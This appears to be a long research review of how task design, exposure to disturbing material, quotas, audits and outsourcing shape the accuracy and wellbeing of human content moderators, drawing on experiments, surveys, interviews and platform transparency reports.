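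In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested feedback with images closer to real work. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells that can be a sign of leukemia. The share of blasts dropped from 50% to 20% without warning. With feedback after every picture, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts became rarer, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's strictness changed significantly.

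Feedback also had a lasting effect. Novices who did the block with feedback first were still reluctant to call a cell a blast in the next block, although half of the cells were blasts again and feedback had stopped. Their criterion c was 0.89, and it did not fall over the 120 pictures before blasts became rare again. Novices who had not yet received feedback started at 0.04, almost neutral. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports the same kind of carry-over among a large group of online volunteers who judged skin lesions. A moderator who moves from a queue of mostly harmless posts to one full of reported threats may therefore be too reluctant to label posts as threats.

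People can also become stricter without feedback if they already know that targets are rare. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people the share of blasts was enough to make them stricter. The professionals in their own study were strict from the start, perhaps because they were used to seeing few blasts.

The clarity of the category also seems to matter. According to Lyu and colleagues, the widening effect is robust for colors and other categories without a sharp boundary, as long as people get no feedback and don't know the base rate. The effect is weaker and less consistent when people compare faces, where there is a definite right answer.

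An experienced moderator knows that most posts are harmless, so she is more likely to miss rare violations than to see ones that aren't there, especially where the rule is clear, as with a ban on selling guns. A new labeler who has to decide whether posts are "demeaning", and who is never told the right answers, is more likely to widen the category. These are inferences from experiments that used dots, cells and faces rather than moderation queues. Neither effect explains the drop that Beck and colleagues found, because their tweets were in random order and hateful or offensive ones were common throughout.

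Employers can't give feedback on every item, because if they knew all the right answers, they wouldn't need the labeler. *When experience does not promote expertise* makes this point about identity checks. Employers can give feedback on check items, whose answers they already know, and a queue could contain more unacceptable check items than real violations. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searching for a rare letter missed it less often when the researchers mixed in trials with a known target and told them afterwards whether they had found it. Here the feedback reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, because it gave people regular experience of finding something.

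The benefit depended on how often the check items contained the letter people had to find. Check items full of slurs might therefore do little to help people catch coded threats. Extra targets can also cause false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and they also led to more false alarms.

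### The post before this one

A queue can affect verdicts even if the share of harmful items never changes. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a crowd worker's verdict depends on the one she gave just before. They used a model of the form

current verdict = β₀ + β₁ × previous verdict + β₂ × expert's verdict

β₁, which measures how a worker's previous answer affects the next one, would be zero if workers judged every item on its own merits. In one task, workers read two sentences and answered a yes-or-no question about which event came first. Among the more accurate workers, β₁ was −0.57, so the odds of a "yes" were about 43% lower after a "yes" than after a "no". A worker who said "yes" half of the time after a "no" would say it only 36% of the time after a "yes".

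Mathur and colleagues offer two explanations. People may expect yes and no answers to alternate, like gamblers who expect red after a run of black. Or an item may look different by contrast with the one before it. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one labeler noticed such a contrast in her own work. After several highly subjective texts in a row, she tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. In moderation, either tendency would lead people to miss some harmful posts when many arrive close together, for instance during an organized harassment campaign.

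But the influence can also go the other way. When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, they scored a translation 0.18 standard deviations higher if it followed a good one than if it followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. Among the workers who passed the quality checks, the influence faded over a batch of 100 sentences, which looks more like learning than fatigue.

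Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a different random order. The previous item still affects each verdict, but the effect varies between workers, so the errors tend to cancel out when their verdicts are combined. This method would also have prevented the main weakness in the study by Beck and colleagues.

### The parole judges

The best-known claim that long sessions change verdicts comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, who analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. At the start of each session, the judges decided in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time. This share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that making many decisions in a row wears judges down and leads them to fall back on the easier answer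 of keeping the prisoner in jail.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the cases were not in random order. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each group. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

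In 2016, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner argued that scheduling could also explain part of the drop in favorable rulings. Favorable rulings took about seven minutes on average and refusals about five. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long shortly before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be short ones that end in refusal. Glöckner simulated judges who planned their time this way and never got tired, and the simulation produced a sizable part of the drop. Fatigue may still have affected the real judges, but the data can't establish how much.

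Moderation queues are rarely in random order, so the share of posts a labeler flags can change during a shift even if her judgment doesn't. Suppose software puts the most suspicious posts first, so that 10% of posts are unacceptable in the first half of a shift and 2% in the second. A labeler who catches 90% of unacceptable posts and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones will flag 10.8% of posts in the first half and 3.8% in the second. A manager who looked only at her flags might conclude that she had stopped paying attention.

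To find out whether a reviewer's verdicts drift during a shift, a manager could place check items at random positions throughout it and compare her early verdicts with her late ones. The manager would need about 100 unacceptable check items in each half of the shift to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75%. That is too many for one person in one day, but a team could review that many within a week.

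## Does repeated exposure to disturbing material change what labelers call harmful?

Long queues can tire labelers whatever the content, but seeing gore, abuse and lies every day could also change their verdicts in at least four ways. They may become numb, so that a post has to be worse before they call it harmful. They may find the material so upsetting that they spend less time on each item. They may become more alert to danger and flag harmless posts. Or they may read a false claim so often that it begins to seem true.

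Repeated exposure could lead to different errors depending on how it changes a labeler. If she becomes numb, content has to be worse before she calls it harmful, so she misses more violations. If she becomes more alert, she flags more harmless content. If she comes to believe a false claim, she will miss it when the rules ban misinformation. If she looks away, she could make either error, depending on which verdict gets her to the next item faster. The best evidence from professional moderators is about belief in false claims.

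### False claims that begin to seem true

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a claim as more accurate if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested it on moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that moderates content for large technology companies. Most of the participants worked in India or the Philippines. Moderators might have been immune because they review content for a living, and earlier experiments had found little or no effect on false claims among people who thought about accuracy when they first read them.

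In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After completing some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of the same 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The increase was similar for true and false headlines, so repetition made moderators more likely to believe a headline without clearly affecting how well they could tell true from false.

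The second experiment tested a remedy on 239 other moderators. Some first rated how interesting the headlines were, as before, while the rest first rated their accuracy. Those who had rated interest later judged repeated false headlines more accurate than new ones. Asking about accuracy at the first exposure removed this effect, both among the moderators and in surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Several of the researchers worked at TaskUs and one at Google, but the team had registered its design and analysis before collecting the data.

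The moderators in these experiments judged headlines but made no moderation decisions. The effect was also small. A rise from 45.3% to 48.5% corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.08 standard deviations in the criterion. If the labeler from earlier sections enforced a ban on false claims and her criterion shifted by the same amount, she would miss 11.5% of unacceptable posts instead of 10%, and wrongly flag 1.6% of acceptable ones instead of 2%.

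But that shift came from reading a headline once, shortly before. Lin and colleagues cite research in which belief grew with further exposures, and a moderator may see the same hoax dozens of times. They also cite Newton's reporting, in which former moderators said the content had gradually made them doubt that 9/11 was a terrorist attack or doubt aspects of the Holocaust. Such interviews can't establish what caused the change, but they suggest that an experiment with a single repetition could understate it.

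Moderators who check posts for misinformation already ask whether each claim is true, so the remedy suggests that those who check for other things are more at risk. Someone looking for nudity or threats may read the same false claims without asking, and might believe more of them if she later moves to a misinformation queue. No one has tested this on real queues.

### Getting used to hate and violence

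Repetition may also make wrongdoing seem less serious. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Pillai, Fazio and Effron in which descriptions of wrongdoing seemed more true but less unethical to people who had already encountered them. *True and Moral by Repetition* calls this weaker condemnation the moral-repetition effect. It would affect even a labeler who never came to agree with what she reads.

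*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two Polish surveys and a small experiment on whether exposure to hate speech makes people less sensitive to it. In the surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, those who often came across hate speech tended to find it less offensive and to be more prejudiced against the groups it attacked. The surveys don't establish that exposure was the cause, because people who don't mind hate speech may spend more time where it is common.

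The experiment avoids this problem. According to International Business Times, university students read five pages from discussion forums, supposedly to judge the pages' design and readability. Those who had read hate speech were less sensitive to it afterwards and more prejudiced against its victims than the other students. But the experiment had only 76 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

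Soral and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean how offensive people find hate speech, not how much of it they catch. A labeler who is no longer shocked by a slur may still know that the rules ban it. Numbness should affect labels more when the rule depends on how bad a post is, for example when it bans only "severe" insults.

Exposure could also change a labeler's idea of what is normal. *Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz, 2020), a survey of Polish adults, found that frequent social media users saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more socially normal than people who got their news from traditional media did. Such a shift could affect labelers' decisions under a rule that asks what most people would find offensive. Because this study was also a survey, it can't establish that exposure caused the difference.

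Research on parents comes closer to labeling because the participants judged one item after another. In *Parental desensitization to violence and sex in movies*, parents watched a series of film clips and gave the youngest age at which a child should see each film. From the start of the series to the end, the average age fell from 16.9 to 13.9 years for violence and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex. If moderators loosened their standards this much, they would miss many more harmful posts.

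A later study, *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG 13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson, 2018), found no such emotional numbing to gun violence. According to a summary by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2018), parents who watched a series of scenes with unjustified shootings became stricter about the right age for viewing. Parents who watched justified shootings did not change the age they recommended, but they increasingly saw the violence as justified.

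The effect of repeated exposure on parents' standards therefore depends on the purpose of the violence, and the same may be true of moderators. After weeks of war footage, a moderator might be quicker to accept that a killing was self-defense but less tolerant of gratuitous cruelty. If her policy makes an exception for justified violence, she would then wrongly allow more killings as self-defense and miss fewer violations involving gratuitous cruelty.

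Doctors have years of exposure to suffering. In *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, 580 physicians with above-average experience rated pain slightly lower than 619 with less experience. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen physician from the less experienced group would give a higher rating than one from the more experienced group about 55% of the time.

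*Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* describes a popular theory that people who see severe suffering every day change their idea of what counts as extreme pain. Doctors may therefore underestimate patients' pain without having become numb to it. A labeler who rates posts from 1 to 5 might likewise save the 5 for the worst thing she has ever seen. However, the paper also notes that the underestimation of pain begins as early as university, so long experience can't be the whole explanation.

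### When exposure makes people stricter

Some evidence points the other way. In one experiment in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, some people read examples of hate speech before answering questions about free speech, while others answered first. Those who read the examples first were less likely to agree that people should be free to express opinions others find deeply offensive. Support for an internet without government censorship was also lower in that group, but only among German participants.

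Being the target of hate may have a similar effect. *SEM analysis of agreement with regulating online hate speech* found that victims of online hate were more aware of the harm it does and more supportive of regulating it. This again comes from a survey, and being attacked differs from reading an attack on someone else, although moderators are in both positions when a post insults a group they belong to.

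The contrast may partly reflect how much people have seen. A few examples could remind them that hate speech is a problem, whereas years of exposure could make them stop reacting. The review *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* reports that bystanders who often encounter hate tend to become desensitized and intervene less. But bystanders, unlike moderators, can ignore a post without judging it, so how often they intervene may be weak evidence of what they would call harmful.

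Numbing may also be reversible. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* cites research in which exercises that encouraged empathy made people more sensitive to hate speech again. An employer who used such exercises would need to check for false alarms as well as misses, because labelers who feel more strongly about hate speech may also flag more posts that only quote it.

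These studies measured feelings, attitudes and ratings. None tested how accurately people applied a written policy to posts with known correct labels before and after long exposure, so any effect on misses and false alarms has to be inferred.

### Distressed moderators

There is much stronger evidence that this work harms moderators than that it makes their decisions worse. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, 24.4% of moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with a figure the paper cites of 17.2% for students on the same questionnaire. About a third of the moderators scored at a level associated with clinical depression, and 28.8% had low wellbeing. Four in five of the company's moderators took part, so the results probably reflect conditions there fairly well.

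Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored only about 0.2 points higher than those who saw such content less often, which suggests that daily exposure matters most.

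Because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't prove that exposure caused the distress. Moderators who were already distressed may find more of the content upsetting and therefore report more exposure. The survey may also understate the harm if the people worst affected had already quit. Spence and DeMarco found the same link with daily exposure in an earlier and quite different sample, so one company's circumstances are unlikely to explain it.

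Moderators who tackled problems directly were less distressed, and those who relied on avoidance, which the questionnaire defines as things like denial and substance use, were more distressed. Nobody measured how long moderators looked at each item or how often they were right, so the survey can't show whether distressed moderators also avoid looking closely at posts. Its closest result to a measure of job performance is that a third of moderators said the company's wellbeing service made them more productive.

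A distressed moderator may be as accurate as anyone else, at least for a while. She might even take more care because she knows how much harm a missed post can do. Employers therefore can't use good accuracy scores as evidence that moderators are well, and they have reason to protect moderators even if their labels are perfect.

### Does blurring an image hide the evidence?

Blurring an image can shield moderators from upsetting details, but they may need to see those details to label it correctly. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested this with Mechanical Turk workers, who each sorted nine images into sexual, graphic, safe or other content. Some saw unblurred images, and others saw images with a medium or strong blur that they couldn't remove. Three more groups started with a strong blur. One could reduce it with a slider, one could click to clear small areas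 permanently, and one could clear small areas temporarily by moving the mouse over them.

The fixed blur reduced accuracy by 11.5 percentage points at medium strength and by 26.9 at high strength. Workers who could remove the blur were about as accurate as those who saw the ordinary images. Their accuracy ranged from 4.5 points lower with the slider to 0.4 points higher with the mouse-over version, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Task time also did not differ significantly between the designs.

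The mouse-over version also seemed easier on workers. Of those who used it, 18% said that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images. Workers with the slider reported more positive feelings than those without any blur. But Das and colleagues compared the designs on many measures of wellbeing, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. Nine images is also far fewer than a moderator reviews in a day, and the team had left out ambiguous ones, which might require a closer look.

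In a 2019 trial at Google, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan had real moderators work with ordinary images for two weeks and then with either grayscale or blurred ones for another two. According to a summary by Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, grayscale increased positive feelings, while blurring reduced them and frustrated the moderators. Neither changed negative feelings. Everyone saw ordinary images first, so the moderators knew what had changed, and those with grayscale may have felt better partly because they expected to.

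Lewitzka and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with two experiments on Mechanical Turk. Participants judged 32 images, some of which showed dead bodies or torture, against rules based on Facebook's. In the first experiment, the team randomly assigned 309 people to see ordinary, blurred or grayscale images. In the second, 365 people chose the format themselves.

Neither blur nor grayscale protected people in either experiment. Their mood worsened and their anxiety rose about as much as with ordinary images, and they had about as many unwanted memories of the images while reading science articles for five minutes afterwards. People who had chosen altered images found these memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people were more likely to choose altered images.

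Many nevertheless believed that the altered images had helped. In the second experiment, 68% of those who chose grayscale and 51% of those who chose blur said it made the task less upsetting. An employer who relied on satisfaction surveys might therefore keep a tool that does little to protect moderators. Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people may have imagined the missing details. Those with blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into it, but the experiments can't establish that this was the reason.

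Any loss of accuracy from blurring appeared negligible, since all groups identified between 13.4 and 13.7 of the 14 clear violations on average. However, the team had replaced or adjusted images that people couldn't recognize when blurred. It also excluded participants who got more than three of the clear violations wrong, so a large loss of accuracy was almost impossible to find. The result doesn't show how blur affects verdicts on difficult images.

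The two papers' findings are compatible if the details that make an image upsetting are often the same ones that break the rules. The fixed blur that Das and colleagues used hid enough detail to cause many wrong verdicts. The lighter blur in the 2026 experiments left the violations visible, and the images stayed just as upsetting. A blur that moderators can remove gradually might still help, because they can stop looking once they have seen enough to decide.

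Many people, though, would rather not use blur or grayscale. In the second experiment by Lewitzka and colleagues, 70% chose ordinary images, and half of those mentioned wanting to make accurate decisions. Moderators with an accuracy target have even more reason to switch these tools off.

### Softening the words

Text is harder to shield people from, because the harm lies in what it means. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people, most of whom had never worked as moderators, moderate 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments with the key words marked. A second saw them with a gray bar over the words that named the target. A third saw comments in which a language model had softened the insults. The last group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

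The table gives the average results for each group of 20. The share of acceptable comments that people wrongly deleted can be calculated from the other two accuracy figures, because half of the comments were hateful.

| | Original text | Target hidden | Insults softened | Both, originals on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
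| Acceptable comments deleted | 4% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |
| Mood afterwards (−24 to 24) | 1.95 | 2.70 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

Park and colleagues found no significant differences in overall accuracy or in the share of hateful comments that people deleted. But individuals varied so much that, in the group with the original text, one person deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%. With this variation and only 20 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was at least about 25 percentage points. It could easily have missed a fall from 90% to 75%, which would matter a great deal to a platform.

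People who could reveal the original words deleted more hateful comments than any other group, but they also deleted more acceptable ones. If the difference is real, they may have become more willing to delete rather than better at recognizing hate. One participant who saw softened insults said she often imagined the worst case and deleted the comment. Hiding words can also lead people to miss hateful comments. In interviews, people who couldn't reveal the originals wanted to change some of their verdicts when they learned the hidden or softened words had been slurs.

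All three groups that saw altered text rated the hateful comments as less severe than the group that saw the original text did, yet two of them deleted slightly more of these comments. A labeler can therefore find a post milder without being more likely to let it through. The comparison with numbness is imperfect because the text changed, not the reader, but it is a reason not to treat lower ratings of offensiveness as proof of more misses.

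As with the images, people felt better protected than they were. Three quarters of the people who read softened insults said the softening protected their wellbeing, but the group's mood and fatigue were no better than those of the group that read the original text. People spent about eight minutes longer on the softened comments, and had to work out what the writers had originally said. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra time may have cancelled out the benefit. A session of less than half an hour may also be too short to show a benefit that builds up over months.

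At least one participant used the softened text to avoid the material. He revealed an original insult only twice and often skipped comments with an offensive tone, because he found this less stressful. This is consistent with distress making people look less closely, but a single interview can't show how common such avoidance is or whether it made his verdicts worse.

Softened text would be hard to use in a workplace with a quota. A labeler who took 44% longer per comment, as this group did, would finish about 69 comments in the time others needed for 100. Unless the employer lowered the quota, they would have to give up the protection or judge each comment faster.

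## How do outsourcing contracts and targets shape moderators' decisions?

The firm that employs a moderator often can't lower her quota on its own. Large platforms outsource much of their moderation but still largely decide the training, policies, software and performance measures, according to *The People Behind the Screens* by UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions that organizes moderators. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on fieldwork in India, likewise describes workers who apply a client's guidelines under targets for both quality and quantity.

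The contractor hires the moderators and makes sure they meet the targets. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2026), a study done with the African Content Moderators Union, reports that one manager had to pressure his team to meet a quota of 50 tasks a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves nearly ten minutes per task. Some moderators in India review about 1,500 items in a shift of the same length, so a quota is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a task.

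When a moderator makes a wrong decision, users bear most of the harm. They may keep receiving threats or lose a post that broke no rule. The moderator may lose a bonus or their job, and the contractor may lose the client. Contracts between platforms and contractors are rarely public, so outsiders don't know what happens to a contractor that misses an accuracy target.

A platform can also replace a contractor. Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya, moderated Facebook until its moderators took legal action. According to *Social media moderators’ lives are getting worse* (2025), an article by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Meta then cancelled the deal and secretly hired a much larger firm, Teleperformance, for a new site in Ghana. A contractor that knows its client can leave is in a weak position to argue about targets, although Meta didn't cancel this deal because of inaccurate moderation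 decisions.

Moderators are in an even weaker position. Of the 63 workers who told Pidoux and colleagues how long their contracts ran, 15 had contracts of less than three months and seven had no contract. Asked about problems at work, 52 of 63 named fear of reprisal for speaking up. Forty named unclear expectations, and moderators who are afraid to ask what a rule means have to guess.

### Sixteen moderators in India

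Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas studied how targets change verdicts in *To let content be or not be* (2025), interviewing 16 commercial moderators in India and watching some of them work over a shared screen. The moderators typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Platforms also expected at least 95% accuracy, which would allow up to 75 wrong verdicts per shift.

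A moderator who reviewed audio for an Indian platform said she would never recommend down-ranking, which makes content less visible without removing it. In her software, down-ranking took four steps, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. If each step took two seconds, down-ranking would take four seconds longer, at least a fifth of the time she had for an item. She skipped the items that needed it. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025) explains that content such as impersonations therefore often stayed up until another moderator dealt with it.

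The University of Queensland describes the opposite result on some platforms, where moderators were more likely to remove such content because removal took fewer steps. The same pressure can therefore lead moderators to leave a harmful post fully visible or to delete one that the policy would only have made less visible. Which happens may depend on whether the software lets moderators skip items. An expert interviewed by the Aapti Institute for its second report, on the software that manages this work, said that moderators could not skip any. In that case, a moderator who wants to avoid the four steps has to either remove or approve the post.

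Moderators make few of the decisions in some kinds of enforcement. On Facebook in the European Union, software carried out all but 26 of the 48,115 demotions for hateful conduct in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

### Removing the yellow words

Another moderator in the India study used software that highlighted suspicious words in yellow. Her supervisor had told her to leave none of them on a profile, and the researchers watched her remove them without considering the context. The software that fills the queue also often separates a post from the surrounding conversation, so a moderator may not have the context to check whether it was a joke.

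Highlighting can help a moderator quickly find the relevant passage of a long text. Meta says its reviewers may have a tool that highlights slurs and dangerous organizations, along with explanations of certain terms. But a moderator who judges a post by the highlighted word alone will remove posts that quote a slur to object to it. If she doesn't read the rest of the text, she will also miss threats that contain no listed word.

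If reviewers simply confirm whatever Meta's detection software highlights, they could make the software worse, because Meta trains it partly on their decisions. Its mistakes would then enter the training data as human labels, and developers may believe that people have checked them.

Over time, moderators also reduced long guidelines to a short list of "dos and don'ts" made up of clear violations. This probably makes decisions on common posts faster and more consistent, but the list is unlikely to include exceptions or rules that come up only once a month.

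Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that moderators look for a plausible verdict more than a consistent one. In their account, moderators combine familiar patterns, their own perceptions, knowledge shared with colleagues and ways of saving time, then reuse what they have learned in later decisions. A shortcut that causes no trouble with a supervisor can therefore become a habit.

### Videos at triple speed

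UNI surveyed 206 moderators worldwide and interviewed more than 40 in six countries. Many said that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. Such bonuses give even salaried moderators much the same reason to hurry as being paid per item would. A moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled within a year. To keep up, moderators watched videos at double or triple speed and skipped meals and toilet breaks.

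At triple speed, a one-minute video takes 20 seconds, and a weapon that appears for half a second is on screen for a sixth of a second. At one site, moderators had to watch two streams of content at once. UNI didn't test whether moderators missed more violations under these conditions, but they probably did at least sometimes.

Targets also discouraged moderators from protecting themselves. They switched off the blurring of disturbing images because it hid details they needed to choose the exact label, and this lowered their performance scores. This fits the experiment by Das and colleagues, in which a blur that people couldn't remove made them less accurate. Two other moderators could filter out the worst material, but when they did, they received few or no tasks, and the system treated them as inactive and did not pay them.

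The workload can vary even within a team. One team leader gave all sexually explicit content to the person who seemed best at judging it. A moderator in Portugal said that some colleagues handled three or four times as much content as others because evening shifts had more posts and fewer people. These differences would make moderators' accuracy scores hard to compare, since a lower score might only reflect a busier shift or a more difficult queue.

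### When software keeps score

In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), moderators and other data workers described how software tracked their speed, accuracy and idle time. Lawrence (a pseudonym) said bonuses, schedules and contract renewals depended closely on these metrics. His employer wanted more tasks per hour and higher accuracy at the same time, even for disturbing material. Workers could also spend months "on the bench", required to stay available without pay.

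Aman, a moderator from Tigray, Ethiopia, had to judge posts about the war there. In many of them, it was hard to tell hate speech from news reporting. He still had to answer yes or no immediately, and he said the ambiguous posts hurt his performance ratings and bonuses. Scoring every post as equally difficult penalizes moderators who happen to receive the hard ones.

People still run many of these workplaces, but Aapti found that software takes over some of a manager's tasks, such as watching workers and measuring their output. Some companies penalize the whole team if it misses a target, so a moderator who takes longer over a difficult post may cost her colleagues money too. One expert told Aapti about a limit of 50 seconds per task, and a participant in one of its consultations said workers could not make a single mistake.

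### Predicting the auditor

A moderator judges posts without knowing the correct answer, but she can learn how her auditor usually decides. If her pay depends on the audit score, she has a financial incentive to give the verdict the auditor is most likely to give, even if she thinks the policy requires a different one.

Suppose an automated quality check marks every post that contains a listed slur as harmful and every other post as acceptable. In a queue of 1,000 posts, 30 are hateful and contain a listed slur, 20 quote one only to condemn it, and 10 are hateful but contain none. One moderator applies the policy perfectly, while another simply follows the word list:

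| | Applies the policy | Follows the word list |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0 | 20 |
| Misses | 0 | 10 |
| True accuracy | 100% | 97% |
| Score from the automated check | 97% | 100% |

With an accuracy target of 98%, the first moderator would lose her bonus and the second would keep hers, even though the second misses a quarter of the hateful posts. If the platform raised the target to 99% to improve quality, moderators would have even more reason to follow the word list.

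Learning to predict a careful auditor's decisions can help moderators apply the platform's policy instead of their own opinions, as the platform wants. But when the auditor is less accurate than the moderator, matching the auditor's decision can mean applying the policy wrongly. This is most likely with local slang, new kinds of abuse and conflicts that the moderator understands better.

Vivian, another worker in Kenya, gave the clearest sign that moderators face this incentive when she said that disagreements with automated quality checks could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. At some of the companies UNI studied, a moderator who made a mistake had to watch the same disturbing material repeatedly until she gave the "correct" verdict, which punishes disagreement even if she loses no pay. In *Interpretation Makes All the Difference*, which draws on interviews with TikTok moderators,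 Gan (2023) also found that company culture encouraged moderators to conform to its norms for making decisions.

None of these accounts shows how often moderators give a verdict they believe is wrong in order to match an auditor. An employer could find out by having moderators privately record the verdict they think the policy requires, then comparing it with the one they submit. If the two differed more often on audited queues than on unaudited ones, the audit would probably be the reason.

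### How reliable are these accounts?

The observations in the India study are stronger evidence than the interviews because the researchers could see a moderator skip an item or delete a word. But 16 participants are too few to show how common such shortcuts are or how many wrong verdicts they cause.

UNI and the African Content Moderators Union both campaign for better conditions, and dissatisfied workers are probably more likely to answer a union's questions. Pidoux and colleagues present their survey of 81 workers as exploratory and don't claim it is representative. Of those workers, 67 were unemployed at the time, and nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya. Several of the researchers had been moderators or data workers and say they lost their jobs because of their activism. AlgorithmWatch sent its questionnaire through encrypted chat groups and doesn't report how many people answered.

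Surveys can also understate problems, because strict confidentiality agreements may keep current employees from talking. Two thirds of the workers who told Pidoux and colleagues about problems at work mentioned such agreements. Former employees can speak more freely, but conditions may have changed since they left.

Academics, unions and journalists describe similar targets in several countries, so the pressure is hard to doubt. Their accounts aren't fully independent, though: Aapti consulted the African Content Moderators Union and cites both UNI and the India study. None of this work checked moderators' verdicts against known correct labels or compared people who had different quotas. Rani and Williams of the International Labour Organization argue in *The human cogs in the AI machine* that pressure for fast, cheap data makes the data worse, but surveys of workers are much better evidence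 of the pressure than of its effect on the data.

The companies dispute much of the criticism. Sama called the allegations about its Facebook moderators "disappointing and inaccurate" and said it invests in training, wellness programs and competitive salaries. Teleperformance told TBIJ that it runs a wellbeing program for moderators and that base pay in Ghana is more than double the minimum wage. Meta said it requires contractors to pay above the local industry standard and expects them to provide counselling. These replies don't address whether moderators can judge accurately at the required speed.

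Conditions also vary between sites. UNI reports that Teleperformance signed an agreement with it in 2022 to respect workers' right to organize, and that the company's moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement. Some decisions can also take more than a few seconds. Meta says that when someone reports content as illegal, complex cases may need guidance from specialized staff and take longer.

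### What platforms disclose in Europe

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires companies to publish reports on their moderation. The required accuracy figures are for software, so the reports need not show how often human moderators are wrong. In the European Commission's templates, platforms report such things as the number of moderators, their languages and their training in a section on human resources, separate from the one on automated systems.

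Even the figures for software are hard to compare. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports to follow the new templates, which covered the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, presumably after rounding, but its software caught only 52% of violations. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content but a sensitivity (the share of violations caught) of 0.15%. If these figures are right, its software missed almost every violation but was still right about nearly every post, because most posts were acceptable.

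The platforms must also enter individual moderation decisions in a public database and say whether software made them. The entries don't seem reliable enough to isolate the human decisions. X listed nearly all of its decisions as manual even though it supposedly made them almost instantly, and Facebook listed none as fully automated while reporting extensive automation elsewhere. Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistencies on all eight platforms they studied.

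Appeals offer another possible measure. Meta reports how many posts it removed from Facebook in the EU under each rule, how many of those removals were automated, and how many posts it restored after an appeal. The shares below can be calculated from its figures for the first half of 2025:

| Rule | Removals made by software | Appeals that led to restoration | Restored posts as a share of removals |
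|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |

Appeals succeeded much more often for nudity, where software made nearly all the removals, than for bullying, where people made most of them. This might be partly because human moderators cause fewer false alarms, but the subject clearly matters as well. Appeals about fraud succeeded more than four times as often as appeals about hateful conduct, even though software removed similar shares of posts for both.

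Human moderators also tend to get the most complex cases, as HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) points out, so even a correct comparison of error rates could make them look worse than they are. Meta cautions that not every restored post was removed by mistake and that not every mistaken removal is reversed. It publishes an overturn rate for automated decisions, 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, but none for human decisions.

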